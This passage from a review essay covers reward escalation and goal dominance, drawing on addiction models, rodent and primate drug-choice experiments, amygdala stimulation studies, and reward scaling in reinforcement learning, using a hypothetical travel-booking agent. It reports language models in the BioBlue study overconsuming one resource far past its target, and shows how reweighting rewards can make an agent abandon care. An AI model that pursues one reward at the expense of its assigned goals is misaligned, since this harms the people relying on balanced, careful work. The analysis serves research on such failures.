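| 10,000 | 1.00 | 25.91 |

In this model, a drug user and someone enjoying an ordinary treat would look much the same for the first few dozen doses. After that, the drug's value rises by 0.0025 with each dose, and it overtakes a rival reward of 2 after about 440 doses. Neither reward changes in size, so repetition alone makes the drug the dominant goal.

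A large enough alternative reward could still draw Redish's simulated agents away from the drug, but it had to be larger for agents with more experience of the drug. The agents were also less sensitive to the drug's cost than to the cost of natural rewards. Redish links the effect of alternatives to evidence that people take less cocaine when they can have money instead, and that treatment programmes offering vouchers for abstinence are partly effective.

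He thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without limit, and expected the body to compensate. In another version of the model, he made every reward and surge 1% less effective after each dose. In the example above, surges could then add at most 0.25 to the value in total. The values stayed finite, and he reports that the agents otherwise behaved similarly.

The model makes a sharper prediction about blocking, a standard result in animal learning. If a tone already predicts food perfectly and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the animal learns little about the light, because the expected food produces no prediction error to learn from. According to Redish, cocaine always produces a prediction error, so when cocaine is the reward, the animal should learn about the light as well.

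Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in rats and found that blocking did occur. A cue that the rats already associated with cocaine prevented them from learning about a second cue. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, trained rats on two levers that both gave a large dose of cocaine, then cut the dose on one. In Redish's model, a smaller dose than expected still produces a positive error, so the value of the lever with the reduced dose should have kept rising. Instead, the rats came to prefer the other lever.

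Another of Redish's predictions was better supported. He expected dopamine to rise both at a cue for cocaine and at the cocaine itself, whereas a fully predicted natural reward produces a response only at the cue. Phillips and colleagues found both rises in rats. Cocaine does seem to cause a dopamine surge that prediction doesn't remove, but the blocking and dose experiments suggest that rats can still correct their estimates of its value, even if that value is very large.

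### Artificial agents with several needs

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the limit set by learning, but it has no satiation unless a designer adds it. In 2018, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir removed the limit set by learning as well. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* adapts Redish's model to an agent that plays Snake, a video game in which a snake grows by eating seeds. They added a "drug" seed alongside the healthy one, worked out conditions under which the agent would become addicted, and produced the behaviour in simulations. This shows that such an agent is possible, but because they built the drug's effect into the learning rule, it is little evidence about whether an ordinary large reward would also cause addiction.

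Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, simulated agents with satiable needs, which had to keep several bodily variables near their set points. Some agents had a single learner with one combined reward, while modular agents had a separate learner for each need and chose actions by combining the learners' preferences. The modular agents coped better when the environment changed, and they kept their advantage as the number of needs increased. They also explored without any added randomness. When the agent has just eaten, for instance, no action brings the food learner much reward, so the other learners can take the agent to places it would not otherwise have visited.

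*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested a different version of the problem, in which language models have to balance needs described in words. It used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, in runs of 100 steps. The prompts described a simulated body, and at each step the models replied with how much to consume. The body's levels also fluctuated randomly, and the environment penalised levels outside a narrow band around the target.

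With one target, both models mostly kept to it. With two independent targets, they often kept both levels close to target for a while, then let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within about ten units of the target of 100 for the first 41 steps. It then began consuming the second resource at almost every step, whether or not the level was already too high, and finished 227 units above the target. In another run, it kept raising the amount it consumed, from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and ended 10,978 units above the target. The first level stayed close to its target in both runs.

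A further test had no upper targets. The models could divide ten units a step between two resources, and the more they had of one, the less reward they got for adding to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku started one run with a near-even split, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the first resource, finishing with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. If the reward for a unit were inversely proportional to the stock, another unit of the neglected resource at the end would have earned about seven times as much reward. A sentence in the prompt saying that balance was beneficial improved performance but didn't remove the failures. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini still ended with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

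The models were giving up reward by behaving this way, so a large reward can't be the cause. They received rewards only as text, so they weren't learning through training either. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started copying their own recent actions, so that a few large requests in a row led to more. They published selected runs to illustrate the failures but gave no overall rates, and they don't claim to have found the mechanism.

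They also suggest changing how developers train such models. If training simply adds up several rewards, the best policy is often to put all effort into whichever yields the most, and a model might carry that habit into tasks where it does badly. They propose rewards that flatten out as the agent gets more of something, though they haven't tested this in training. For the travel agent, suppose each booking of the day earned 8 divided by its number, so the first earned 8, the second 4 and the third 2.7. From the fifth booking onwards, finishing a hard trip would earn less than the 2 for staying within the limit, and the agent would do better to stop.

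## Escalating drug intake and the loss of other rewards

Rats that can take cocaine for many hours a day tend to take more of it as the weeks go by. Researchers call this escalation, and many treat it as the animal counterpart of addiction. The dose in each infusion usually stays the same, and the rat raises its intake by taking more infusions. The reward itself is therefore usually not escalating, although the result looks like what people fear from an escalating reward, in which one goal displaces the others.

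### One hour a day or six

Until 1998, experimenters usually gave rats access to cocaine for three hours a day or less, which keeps their intake steady and easier to study. That year, Ahmed and Koob let 12 rats give themselves intravenous cocaine for one hour a day and another 12 for six hours. As Koob reports in *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (2013), the one-hour rats kept a steady intake. The six-hour rats were taking significantly more by the fifth session than in the first, and their intake kept rising. When experimenters varied the dose after escalation, both groups adjusted their intake, but the six-hour rats took almost twice as much cocaine as the one-hour rats at every dose.

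In a later experiment, the rats had an electrode in the brain's reward pathway, and the experimenters measured each rat's threshold, the weakest stimulation it would work for. Six hours of access to cocaine raised the threshold. It had not come back down by the next session, so it climbed from day to day, while it stayed level in rats with one hour of access and in rats that got no cocaine. The threshold began to climb before intake did, and the two rises were closely correlated. Threshold and intake also rose together in rats with long access to heroin, methamphetamine or nicotine.

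This order of events suggests that a less sensitive reward system makes rats take more of the drug, although both changes could have a common cause. Koob also cites more direct evidence from drugs that block corticotropin-releasing factor, a chemical messenger in the brain's stress response. These blockers eliminated the extra intake that came with long access to cocaine, heroin or nicotine.

### A set point that moves

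Koob explains the findings by allostasis, in which the body keeps reassessing its needs and moves its set points instead of returning to them. Koob proposes that an opposite, unpleasant state follows the pleasant effect of a drug, builds up and fades slowly, and grows with repetition. A rat that takes the drug again before this state has faded starts from a lower point than last time and needs more cocaine to feel as good. At first it takes cocaine for the pleasant effect, and later increasingly for relief.

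Suppose a rat takes cocaine until it reaches a set point of 10 units, and each infusion supplies one unit. It will take 10 infusions, or five if the experimenter doubles the dose. If its set point rises to 20 units, it will take 20 infusions, or 10 at the doubled dose. The six-hour rats showed this pattern, taking almost twice as much at every dose.

The travel agent would be more like a long-access rat if it finished more bookings every week for a constant reward of 1 each, rather than a rising reward. The one-hour and six-hour conditions differ in length of training and total reward, but not in the size of each reward, so comparing them can't show what a gradual or sudden increase in reward size does.

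Intake doesn't reliably show how much a rat values each dose. In *Alternating self-administration sessions of cocaine and heroin impact drug-related motivation and vocalisations* (2025), experimenters cut the dose of heroin from day to day, and rats made up for it by taking more infusions. Steadily raising the dose might therefore lead rats to take fewer infusions, even if they valued each one more.

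Other researchers doubt that the need for relief drives escalation. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, point to experiments with intermittent access, in which rats repeatedly get a drug for five minutes and then wait 25. With cocaine, these rats take much less in total than long-access rats, but they also escalate, and afterwards they work harder for the drug. Soon after the last session, dopamine activity is weaker in long-access rats and stronger in intermittent-access rats. Robinson and Berridge infer that repeated bursts of a drug make the brain's motivational system more responsive to it, whether or not the rat enjoys it more.

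A fentanyl experiment by Fragale and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of timing. One group had access to fentanyl for one continuous hour a day, and another had a total of one hour in five-minute periods spread over six hours. Of these two, only the second escalated its intake, and its motivation for fentanyl was still raised about a week later. A third group had six continuous hours and took more fentanyl than the intermittent group, but its motivation rose only briefly. However, only the continuous groups had to wait 20 seconds after each infusion. When D'Ottavio and colleagues removed that wait from continuous access to heroin, motivation rose to about the intermittent level. The timing of rewards can therefore affect motivation more than their total does.

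### Cocaine against food and sweet water

Standard long-access experiments can't show whether a drug displaces other rewards, because the lever is usually the only source of reward in the cage. Testing this requires giving the animal a choice between rewards. Banks and Negus (2012), in *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*, review about 40 years of such experiments, most of them with monkeys and cocaine. In the first to offer a choice between a drug and another kind of reward, monkeys chose between cocaine and food in a closed economy. They chose cocaine almost every time for eight days, although they lost 6 to 10% of their body weight.

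Monkeys choose cocaine over food more often as the dose rises. They choose cocaine less often when the food portion is larger, and more often when they have already eaten. Given two doses of cocaine, they almost always choose the larger unless it is delayed long enough. These results fit the first premise of the worry about escalating rewards, that agents devote more of their behaviour to a reward when it is larger relative to the alternatives.

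Most rats, however, prefer sweetened water to cocaine. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose eight times a day between 0.25 milligrams of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats could sample each reward twice before choosing, and the choices were ten minutes apart so that one dose had mostly worn off before the next decision. 94% of the rats preferred saccharin. On average, rats chose cocaine about 16% of the time, but rats whose cocaine lever delivered nothing still pressed it 8% of the time.

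Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the preference by raising the dose of cocaine in 11 rats from 0.25 milligrams to 0.75 and then 1.5, half the dose that causes convulsions. They kept each dose for at least five days. The rats ran about more on the larger doses, but they chose saccharin as often as before. This test comes closer to an escalating reward than long access does, because the experimenters raised one reward in steps and kept the other constant. In matching-law terms, the rats' sensitivity to dose was close to zero over a sixfold range.

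Rats still preferred saccharin to cocaine when the saccharin was delayed by 18 seconds, even though cocaine takes only about six seconds to act after a press. Their preference for saccharin grew stronger when the number of presses required for each reward rose from two to eight.

The rats' history with cocaine mattered surprisingly little:

| Experience before the choice | Rats | Number that preferred cocaine |
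|---|---|---|
| No drug | 43 | 1 |
| Had learned to prefer the cocaine lever to one that gave nothing | 24 | 2 |
| Six hours of cocaine a day for 18 days | 11 | 0 |

In the long-access group, the dose was 0.25 milligrams in the first hour of each daily session and 0.75 milligrams in the other five hours. Lenoir and colleagues used the larger dose to speed up escalation, and daily intake rose from 7.3 to 26 milligrams. The dose rose once within each session and started low again the next day, so it did not increase gradually over training. Still, the rats took large doses and a large total amount of cocaine, and after ten days of choosing, none of them preferred it. Under Redish's model, in which repetition keeps adding to a drug's value, we would expect more rats to come to prefer cocaine.

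Eleven rats are too few to rule out a susceptible minority. If one rat in five came to prefer cocaine after long access, about 9% of 11-rat samples would include no such rat. But Banks and Negus found a similar result in monkeys. They gave the monkeys extra daily sessions with cocaine, which raised their intake more than tenfold and disrupted their performance in the choice sessions. Neither the extra cocaine nor its withdrawal significantly changed how the monkeys chose between cocaine and food.

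### Why monkeys and rats chose differently

The alternative to cocaine probably explains much of the difference. In most of the monkey experiments, it was unsweetened or only lightly sweetened food. Lenoir and colleagues add that in the experiments with lightly sweetened pellets, getting the food took ten times as much effort as getting the cocaine. Rats also prefer cocaine to some alternatives, including plain water when they aren't thirsty.

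Hunger doesn't explain the difference between the rats and the monkeys. Lenoir's rats had free access to food in their home cages, while the monkeys in the closed economy did not, which should have made the monkeys want food more. Differences in sweetness and in the work required for each reward can't fully explain it either. In one experiment where both rewards required the same work, every monkey clearly preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. Monkeys may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats, or a dry pellet may be less attractive than a sweet drink. Lenoir and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

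An animal's history affects its choices more with opioids. Banks and Negus report that monkeys dependent on opioids choose them much more often during withdrawal, and that methadone, a long-acting opioid, prevents the increase. As long as the monkeys keep getting enough of the drug, their choice between it and food generally stays the same. This supports Koob's idea that animals take drugs for relief, at least in the case of opioids. The choice tests gave less support to his proposed mechanism, because a drug that blocks corticotropin-releasing factor was not as effective as morphine at preventing the increase.

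In *Demand for heroin in rats*, Kearns, Bird and colleagues (2025) increased the number of lever presses required for heroin in steps from 1 to 128. Some rats could also press another lever six times for two minutes of safety from electric shocks. As heroin required more presses, these rats gave it up sooner than rats with no alternative and earned more safety, so safety was a substitute for heroin.

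Saccharin had a different effect. Female rats with easy access to saccharin took more heroin overall than females without it, while males showed no clear difference. When the experimenters made saccharin harder to get instead, rats that also had easy access to heroin tended to take more saccharin while it was still easy to get. The groups were small, and the effect on females was weak by some measures. Still, heroin did not displace saccharin here, although we would expect it to if the two simply competed.

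### Company and individual differences

Social contact competes strongly with drugs as a reward. *What does a dollar mean to you?* (2025) describes experiments by Venniro and colleagues in which every rat always chose time with another rat over cocaine, unless the experimenters substantially delayed the contact or paired it with punishment. According to the review *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* (2021), rewarding social contact can protect rats from taking cocaine and heroin even after extensive experience of the drugs. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) extends this work to relapse by studying rats that could meet young rats after ten days of cocaine or heroin.

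In *Large-scale behavioral characterization of oxycodone self-administration in heterogeneous stock rats* (2026), 542 rats from a genetically varied stock could take the opioid oxycodone for two hours a day and later for 12. On average, they took more in the first hour from the fourth long session onwards and worked harder for each infusion afterwards, but individual rats varied widely. Robinson and Berridge cite a comparison of many rat strains in which genes accounted for roughly a quarter to a half of the variation in oxycodone intake. Sex also affects escalation, but not consistently. Males escalated more on fentanyl in one experiment, and females escalated more on heroin in two others.

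A general appetite for rewards doesn't seem to explain which animals escalate their drug intake. In *Behavioral and transcriptomic markers of susceptibility to escalate fentanyl intake* (2026), experimenters first measured how hard 72 rats would work for sugar. The rats that worked harder did not learn to take fentanyl any faster, and their intake did not climb more steeply over 21 six-hour sessions. Effort for sugar predicted only how much fentanyl a rat took in the first of those sessions.

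### Choosing out of habit

Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value, and habitual if it doesn't. A rat acting out of habit may go on choosing a reward that it no longer wants. One theory of addiction holds that drug taking begins as goal-directed and becomes a habit. Rats that switch readily from cocaine to saccharin seem to be evidence against this theory, although their preference for saccharin could also be a habit.

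Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed (2019), in *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, tested this possibility with water because its value is easy to change. When thirsty, 24 of 25 rats preferred water to cocaine. Letting them drink for one or two hours before the session did not change their preference. The experimenters then also offered free water between choices. The rats drank little of the water they chose, but they still chose it more often than cocaine.

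The preference reversed only with practice. The experimenters alternated free-water sessions with sessions in which the rats were thirsty, and the rats did not reliably prefer cocaine until the seventh free-water session. In the first six, they left the water untouched about half the times they chose it. Vandaele and colleagues conclude that the rats had learned a new rule, using their own thirst as the cue for which lever to press, and had not become flexible again.

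In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020) made saccharin less valuable to rats that preferred it to cocaine, and again concluded that the preference was habitual. Habit could therefore be sustaining some of the preference for saccharin that Lenoir and colleagues observed. But habit can't have created that preference, because rats with no experience of either reward favoured saccharin by the second day, and rats that had learned to prefer the cocaine lever soon switched to saccharin.

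These results complicate the use of choice share as a measure of goal dominance, because the sated rats mostly chose water even though they had little use for it. Habits also tend to preserve whichever choice the animal has practised, whether or not it is a drug.

### Punishment and a minority that persists

Punishment tests measure sacrifice, the other sign of goal dominance. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014) trained rats to press one lever to gain access to a second, which delivered cocaine. The rats then had cocaine for either one or six hours a day for 12 days. Afterwards, half of their attempts on the first lever ended in a foot shock and no cocaine. Some rats could also get sugar solution by poking their noses into a hole.

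Every group sought less cocaine once the shocks began. The six-hour rats cut down less than the one-hour rats when no sugar was available, but by the same amount on average when it was. Pelloux and colleagues suggest that access to sugar shifted the rats from habitual to goal-directed seeking, so that the threat of shock could influence them again, but they did not test this directly.

A minority of rats kept pressing more than 100 times a session despite the shocks. Such rats were more common after six-hour access, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline, and having sugar available did not make them rarer. They worked for sugar as much as the other rats did, both before the shocks began and in the last four days of punishment. Cocaine was dominant in the sense that these rats endured shocks to get it, but it had not displaced their pursuit of sugar.

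### Whether other rewards lose their pull

The rising thresholds are the best evidence in these experiments that heavy drug use weakens other rewards. The brain stimulation had not changed, but rats would no longer work for currents that used to be enough. The experimenters tested the rats hours after the cocaine sessions, with no drug available, so the rats were not just choosing cocaine over the stimulation.

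It is less clear how long the loss lasts. Koob reports that some thresholds stay high for up to a week after a drug is withdrawn. Robinson and Berridge review experiments in which rats worked less for food soon after a course of morphine or heroin but more than usual after a longer break, which suggests that their loss of interest in food was temporary. Some studies did not find this pattern.

Any explanation of the high thresholds must also account for the long-access rats that readily chose saccharin. Heavy use may dull all rewards together, including cocaine. In the matching formula, halving both reward magnitudes leaves their ratio unchanged, so the drug's share of choices would also stay the same. A rat that got less from every reward could then take far more cocaine than before without becoming more likely to choose it over something sweet.

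## Wanting that narrows without a larger reward

Rats can also come to pursue one of two identical rewards almost exclusively. Experimenters produce this preference by stimulating the central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, each time the rat earns the reward they have chosen.

### Wanting, liking and expecting

Incentive salience is the motivational pull of a reward, or of a cue that predicts it. Psychologists often call it "wanting", in quotation marks, because it need not involve conscious desire. They measure it by what an animal approaches, chooses and works for. Pleasure, or "liking", is separate from "wanting". In rats, psychologists measure it by how the face and tongue react to a taste.

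Incentive salience also differs from learned value. A cue's pull depends partly on what the animal has learned to expect and partly on its brain state when it meets the cue, so the pull can change without new learning. The smell of a bakery attracts a hungry person more than someone who has just eaten, even if both know equally well what the bread tastes like.

The central amygdala seems to help direct wanting toward particular cues. Rats differ in which reward cue they prefer to approach and nibble. In *Which Cue to "Want?"*, Mahler and Berridge activated opioid receptors in the central amygdala and found that this made a rat's preferred cue even more attractive.

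### Two identical rewards

Later experiments used optogenetics, a technique for switching on neurons with light. Experimenters inject a virus that makes neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then shine a laser on them through an optical fibre. Control rats get a virus without that protein, so the laser does not activate their neurons.

Robinson, Warlow and Berridge (2014), in *Optogenetic excitation of central amygdala amplifies and narrows incentive motivation*, offered rats two identical sucrose rewards and paired one of them with laser stimulation of the central amygdala. The rats pursued that reward intensely and ignored the other. Stimulation also raised their breakpoint, the amount of work at which a rat gives up as each successive reward requires more. Stimulating the basolateral amygdala, a neighbouring region, did not produce this strong preference.

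The stimulation did not strengthen the rats' "liking" reactions to sucrose or simply make them want to eat more. They would not work for the laser alone, and they did not try to escape it. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the stimulation changed how much the rats wanted the sucrose paired with it, and was not itself rewarding.

*Optogenetic Central Amygdala Stimulation Intensifies and Narrows Motivation for Cocaine* (2017) describes the same design with two identical doses of cocaine. Female rats soon took almost only the laser-paired dose, and they took more cocaine overall. Their breakpoint for cocaine rose tenfold, and they bit the hole they poked for the paired dose. They never worked for the laser alone.

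Suppressing the central amygdala had the opposite effect. Rats took less cocaine or did not learn to take it, so the region also contributes to ordinary motivation for the drug. *The Central Nucleus of the Amygdala Encodes the Motivation to Pursue Ethanol* (Castro, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from unstimulated rats that fit this. Neurons in the region responded when a rat got the chance to earn alcohol, when it pressed the lever and when it drank.

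In *Optogenetic Activation of the Central Amygdala Generates Addiction-like Preference for Reward*, Tom, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) measured how much rats would sacrifice for sucrose paired with laser stimulation. Two levers gave the same sucrose, but one also delivered the laser, and the rats came to choose that lever almost exclusively. They still preferred it when the other lever gave much more sucrose, and when the laser lever brought delays, extra work or increasingly strong foot shocks. Most rats began to use the other lever once the shocks became severe, but about 20% never did. As in the earlier experiments, the laser alone was not rewarding.

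### Sucrose, cocaine and a rod that gives shocks

In the next experiment, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) let rats choose between two different rewards, sucrose and intravenous cocaine (*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*). They paired the laser with sucrose for five rats and with cocaine for six. In five control rats, the laser had no effect.

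By the fourth day, the stimulated rats chose the paired reward 87% of the time, whichever of the two it was, while the control rats chose it 49% of the time. When only one hole was open, the stimulated rats took an average of 3 seconds to poke the paired hole and 97 seconds to poke the other. They also kept poking the paired hole during the pause after each reward, when poking earned them nothing. The control group was small and varied a good deal, but the pairing could evidently make either reward dominant.

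They then paired the stimulation with something painful. Other rats entered a chamber with an electrified rod sticking out of one wall, and the laser came on whenever they were within two centimetres of it. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could, and many kicked bedding over it. The stimulated rats touched it five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at the shocks just as the control rats did, which suggests that the shocks still hurt. But they soon came back, and most chewed the rod.

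When the experimenters put a large block in the way, all five stimulated rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod. In a separate test without the rod, stimulated rats worked to hear a sound that had accompanied it, much as rats work for a cue that predicts food.

In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the shock-rod experiment to find out which neurons were responsible for the attraction. Stimulating only the neurons with D1 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor, attracted rats to the rod as strongly as stimulating central amygdala neurons in general. Both groups received about 14 shocks a day, while control rats received fewer than two. Rats avoided the rod when the laser stimulated only neurons with D2 receptors, or only neurons that release corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), the stress messenger in Koob's theory of addiction.

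On the fourth day, the laser stayed off and the rod still gave shocks. Contacts fell to about 22% of their earlier level in the general group and below 15% in the D1 group, then rose again when the laser came back on the fifth day. The attraction depended mostly on the state of the brain at the time, since we would expect it to fade more slowly if the rats had simply learned that the rod was good. However, the general group still touched the rod somewhat more than control rats did while the laser was off.

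### Whether the laser adds a reward

If the laser were itself a reward, the paired option would simply pay more, and these results would add little to the finding that large rewards win. A rough calculation shows what would distinguish this from a change in wanting. Suppose that sucrose and cocaine are each worth 1 to a rat and that its choices match their values. An 87-to-13 split then means that the laser has raised the value of the paired reward to about 6.7. It could do this by adding 5.7 to the value of whatever it accompanies, or by multiplying that value by 6.7. The two rules give different predictions for an object that is worth nothing, such as a dummy rod that gives no shocks, and for one with a negative value, here set arbitrarily at −1:

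| Paired with the laser | Value without laser | If the laser adds 5.7 | If the laser multiplies by 6.7 | What stimulated rats did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sucrose or cocaine | 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Strongly preferred it |
| Dummy rod | 0 | 5.7 | 0 | Touched it no more than control rats did |
| Shock rod | −1 | 4.7 | −6.7 | Kept returning to it |

Neither rule fits all three results. Adding a reward should have drawn the rats to the dummy rod, and multiplying the value should have driven them further from the shock rod. Warlow and colleagues propose that the effect depends on the situation. When the rats could not avoid the shocks, the same kind of stimulation made them more defensive towards the cue that warned of a shock. This proposal fits the evidence, but it is little help in predicting the direction of the effect in a new situation.

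The dummy rod is strong evidence against simple addition because the rats received the laser as they did with the shock rod. Tests of whether rats will work for the laser alone can use shorter bursts, and a rat might ignore a short burst but still find a longer one rewarding. For example, Baumgartner, Granillo and colleagues (2022), in *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems*, gave eight seconds of stimulation with each dose of cocaine but only three seconds in the test without cocaine.

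Even with the shorter bursts, most of their rats did work for the laser, at low to moderate rates. The researchers stimulated only CRF neurons, in either the central amygdala or the nucleus accumbens, another region involved in motivation. At either site, stimulation made rats prefer the paired dose of cocaine to an identical one and doubled their breakpoint. (Breakpoints exaggerate differences in intake because the required work rises steeply. On this schedule, a rat that reached 40 responses instead of 20 earned only three more doses.) Since the rats sought out the stimulation, Baumgartner and colleagues argue that CRF neurons can increase drug taking without causing distress, whereas Koob's theory links these neurons to the relief of distress.

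In the shock-rod experiment by Nguyen and Berridge, about 60% of the rats with general or D1 stimulation worked for the laser alone, some at very high rates. The rest never did, but they touched the rod almost as often. With general stimulation, they averaged 14.5 contacts a day, compared with 16.9 for rats that worked for the laser. With D1 stimulation, the averages were 13.8 and 17.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 11 rats did not work for the laser, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The gap was wider on the day the laser came back, at 9.7 contacts against 15.9 with general stimulation and 8.5 against 15.4 with D1 stimulation. The laser may therefore have been an extra reward for some rats, but that reward is unlikely to explain the whole attraction, since rats that did not work for the laser still took many more shocks than control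 rats.

The strongest evidence that the stimulation is itself a reward comes from rats with long experience of the opioid fentanyl. In *Optogenetic Central Amygdala Stimulation is Highly Reinforcing and Strongly Outcompetes Fentanyl Self-Administration*, Chaloux-Pinette, Vela Mirelez-Prince and colleagues found that pairing fentanyl with stimulation increased how much fentanyl rats took, but that rats also worked hard for the stimulation alone. Males chose stimulation over fentanyl even when it required increasing effort, came after a delay or was available only intermittently.

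Females also worked hard for the stimulation, but they did not prefer it to fentanyl when they could take as much of each as they wanted. Both sexes preferred the stimulation when they had to choose one or the other on each trial. Chaloux-Pinette and colleagues conclude that the stimulation does not appear to make fentanyl more reinforcing. In their experiment, it seems to have competed with the drug as a reward, as electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus competes with food.

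The rats were used to opioids, and the laser stimulated the front part of their central amygdala. Either condition might explain why the results differ from the earlier ones. Whatever the reason, experimenters can't assume that a laser-paired reward and an unpaired one are equal just because they contain the same sugar or drug. They have to test the laser alone, preferably in the same animals and with bursts of the same length.

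### When existing preferences get in the way

The stimulation doesn't always override what a rat already prefers. Fraser, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption*, gave rats two bottles and turned on the laser whenever the rats licked from one. The bottles contained sucrose, alcohol or alcohol made bitter with quinine. When both held the same drink, the rats drank more from the laser-paired bottle. But when the laser was paired with alcohol and the other bottle held sucrose, which rats usually prefer, the laser did not reliably increase how much alcohol they drank. When the alcohol in this comparison was bitter, the laser had no effect on intake.

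Laser stimulation could reverse a weaker preference. Rats like maltodextrin, another sweet carbohydrate, nearly as much as sucrose, and they drank more of it than of sucrose when the laser accompanied it. Stimulated rats also drank more of the bitter alcohol when the other bottle held plain alcohol. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the central amygdala directs motivation towards the preferred option, and that the preferences may come from elsewhere in the brain.

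This may help explain why the choice between sucrose and cocaine was so easy to control. The control rats chose the two about equally, so the stimulation had little preference to overcome. A limit set by preference is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Tom and colleagues, in which a much larger sucrose reward failed to make rats switch back. Perhaps rats distinguish less sharply between amounts of the same drink than between drinks that taste very different.

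The drinking pattern also supports the distinction between wanting and liking. Rats take more licks in each bout when a drink tastes better. Stimulation made the rats start more bouts but mostly left the number of licks per bout unchanged, so they apparently didn't find the drink any tastier. The main exception was bitter alcohol, where the bouts also grew longer.

### Dominance with equal rewards

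In the matching formula, the stimulation acts like a bias, *b*, of about 6.7. If the rat's sensitivity to reward size were 0.5, the unpaired reward would have to be about 45 times as large as the paired one for the rat to choose both equally often. The formula fits one-at-a-time choices poorly, so the exact figure means little, but it shows that a strong bias can outweigh a large difference in reward.

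An animal can therefore direct nearly all of its behaviour towards one goal even when the nominal reward is the same as the alternative's. The evidence is strongest for rats that would not work for the laser alone. For rats that would, the laser-paired option may have been more rewarding. Both cases are compatible with the premise that a larger reward takes a larger share of behaviour, but dominance alone is not evidence that a reward was too large. If one goal becomes dominant while its reward is rising, the experimenter still needs a comparison agent whose reward did not rise.

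Standard reinforcement learning has no separate quantity for wanting, so the mechanism doesn't carry over directly to software. A designer could imitate it by multiplying one learned value when the agent chooses. Suppose the travel agent learned that, on a hard trip, booking and stopping were each worth 2. Multiplying the value of booking by 4 would make the agent choose as if the task reward had risen to 8, although the rewards in its training records were equal.

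## What changing the reward's size does inside a learning algorithm

Engineers can calculate how a larger reward will affect an agent because they write its learning rule. The effect depends on whether every reward grows or only one, and on how the algorithm processes rewards before learning from them. Some common algorithms train an agent the same way whether its only reward is 1 or 1,000.

### Scaling every reward and scaling one

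If designers multiply every reward by the same positive number, the best policy stays the same. Each policy's expected total grows by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, as *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows in a short proof. On a hard trip, booking beats stopping whether the rewards are 8 and 2 or 80 and 20. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) shows that adding a constant to every reward makes no difference either. (This needs the agent to receive the same number of rewards whatever it does. An extra point for every step would encourage the travel agent to take longer.)

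Multiplying only one of several rewards can change the best policy. Suppose an agent chooses between two options that differ in how well they do the task and how much care they take:

| Option | Task score | Care score | Total with task weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | *w* |
| Y | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6*w* + 1 |

X is better when 0.4*w* is more than 1, or when *w* is more than 2.5. Raising the weight by just 8%, from 2.4 to 2.6, therefore changes the best policy from always choosing Y to always choosing X, and the care score drops from 1 to 0. Raising the weight further changes nothing, because the best policy already always chooses X.

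A compromise option can make the change more gradual if it is good enough. Suppose option Z scores 0.9 on the task and 0.5 on care. It is the best choice for weights between about 1.7 and 5, so care falls in two steps. If Z scored only 0.75 on the task, it would never be the best choice, because alternating between X and Y would give the same care score and a higher task score, 0.8. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that weighted sums in general can miss such compromises.

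A classical result limits how much a growing task reward can harm the agent's other goals. As long as every weight is positive, the best policy never gives up one goal without gaining on another. If a cheap ticket would do for a trip, the best policy buys it however large the task reward becomes. So if a growing task reward makes the agent careless on such trips, the cause must be how it learns, because the new rewards do not favour carelessness.

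### A larger reward as a larger step

Many algorithms learn by adjusting a score for each action. In the simplest version, the agent has one score θ per action and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

The agent's average reward is *J*, the sum of each action's probability times its reward. A small increase in θ for action *a* raises that action's probability at a rate of π(*a*)(1 − π(*a*)), and lowers the probability of each other action *b* at a rate of π(*a*)π(*b*). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on *J*:

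$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big)$$

The term in brackets is the advantage. A policy-gradient algorithm moves each score in the direction that raises *J*, by an amount that depends on a step size α:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big)$$

A real agent doesn't know every reward in advance, so it tries actions and estimates this update from the results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives the general form of the update, which also covers long sequences of actions such as the words of an answer.

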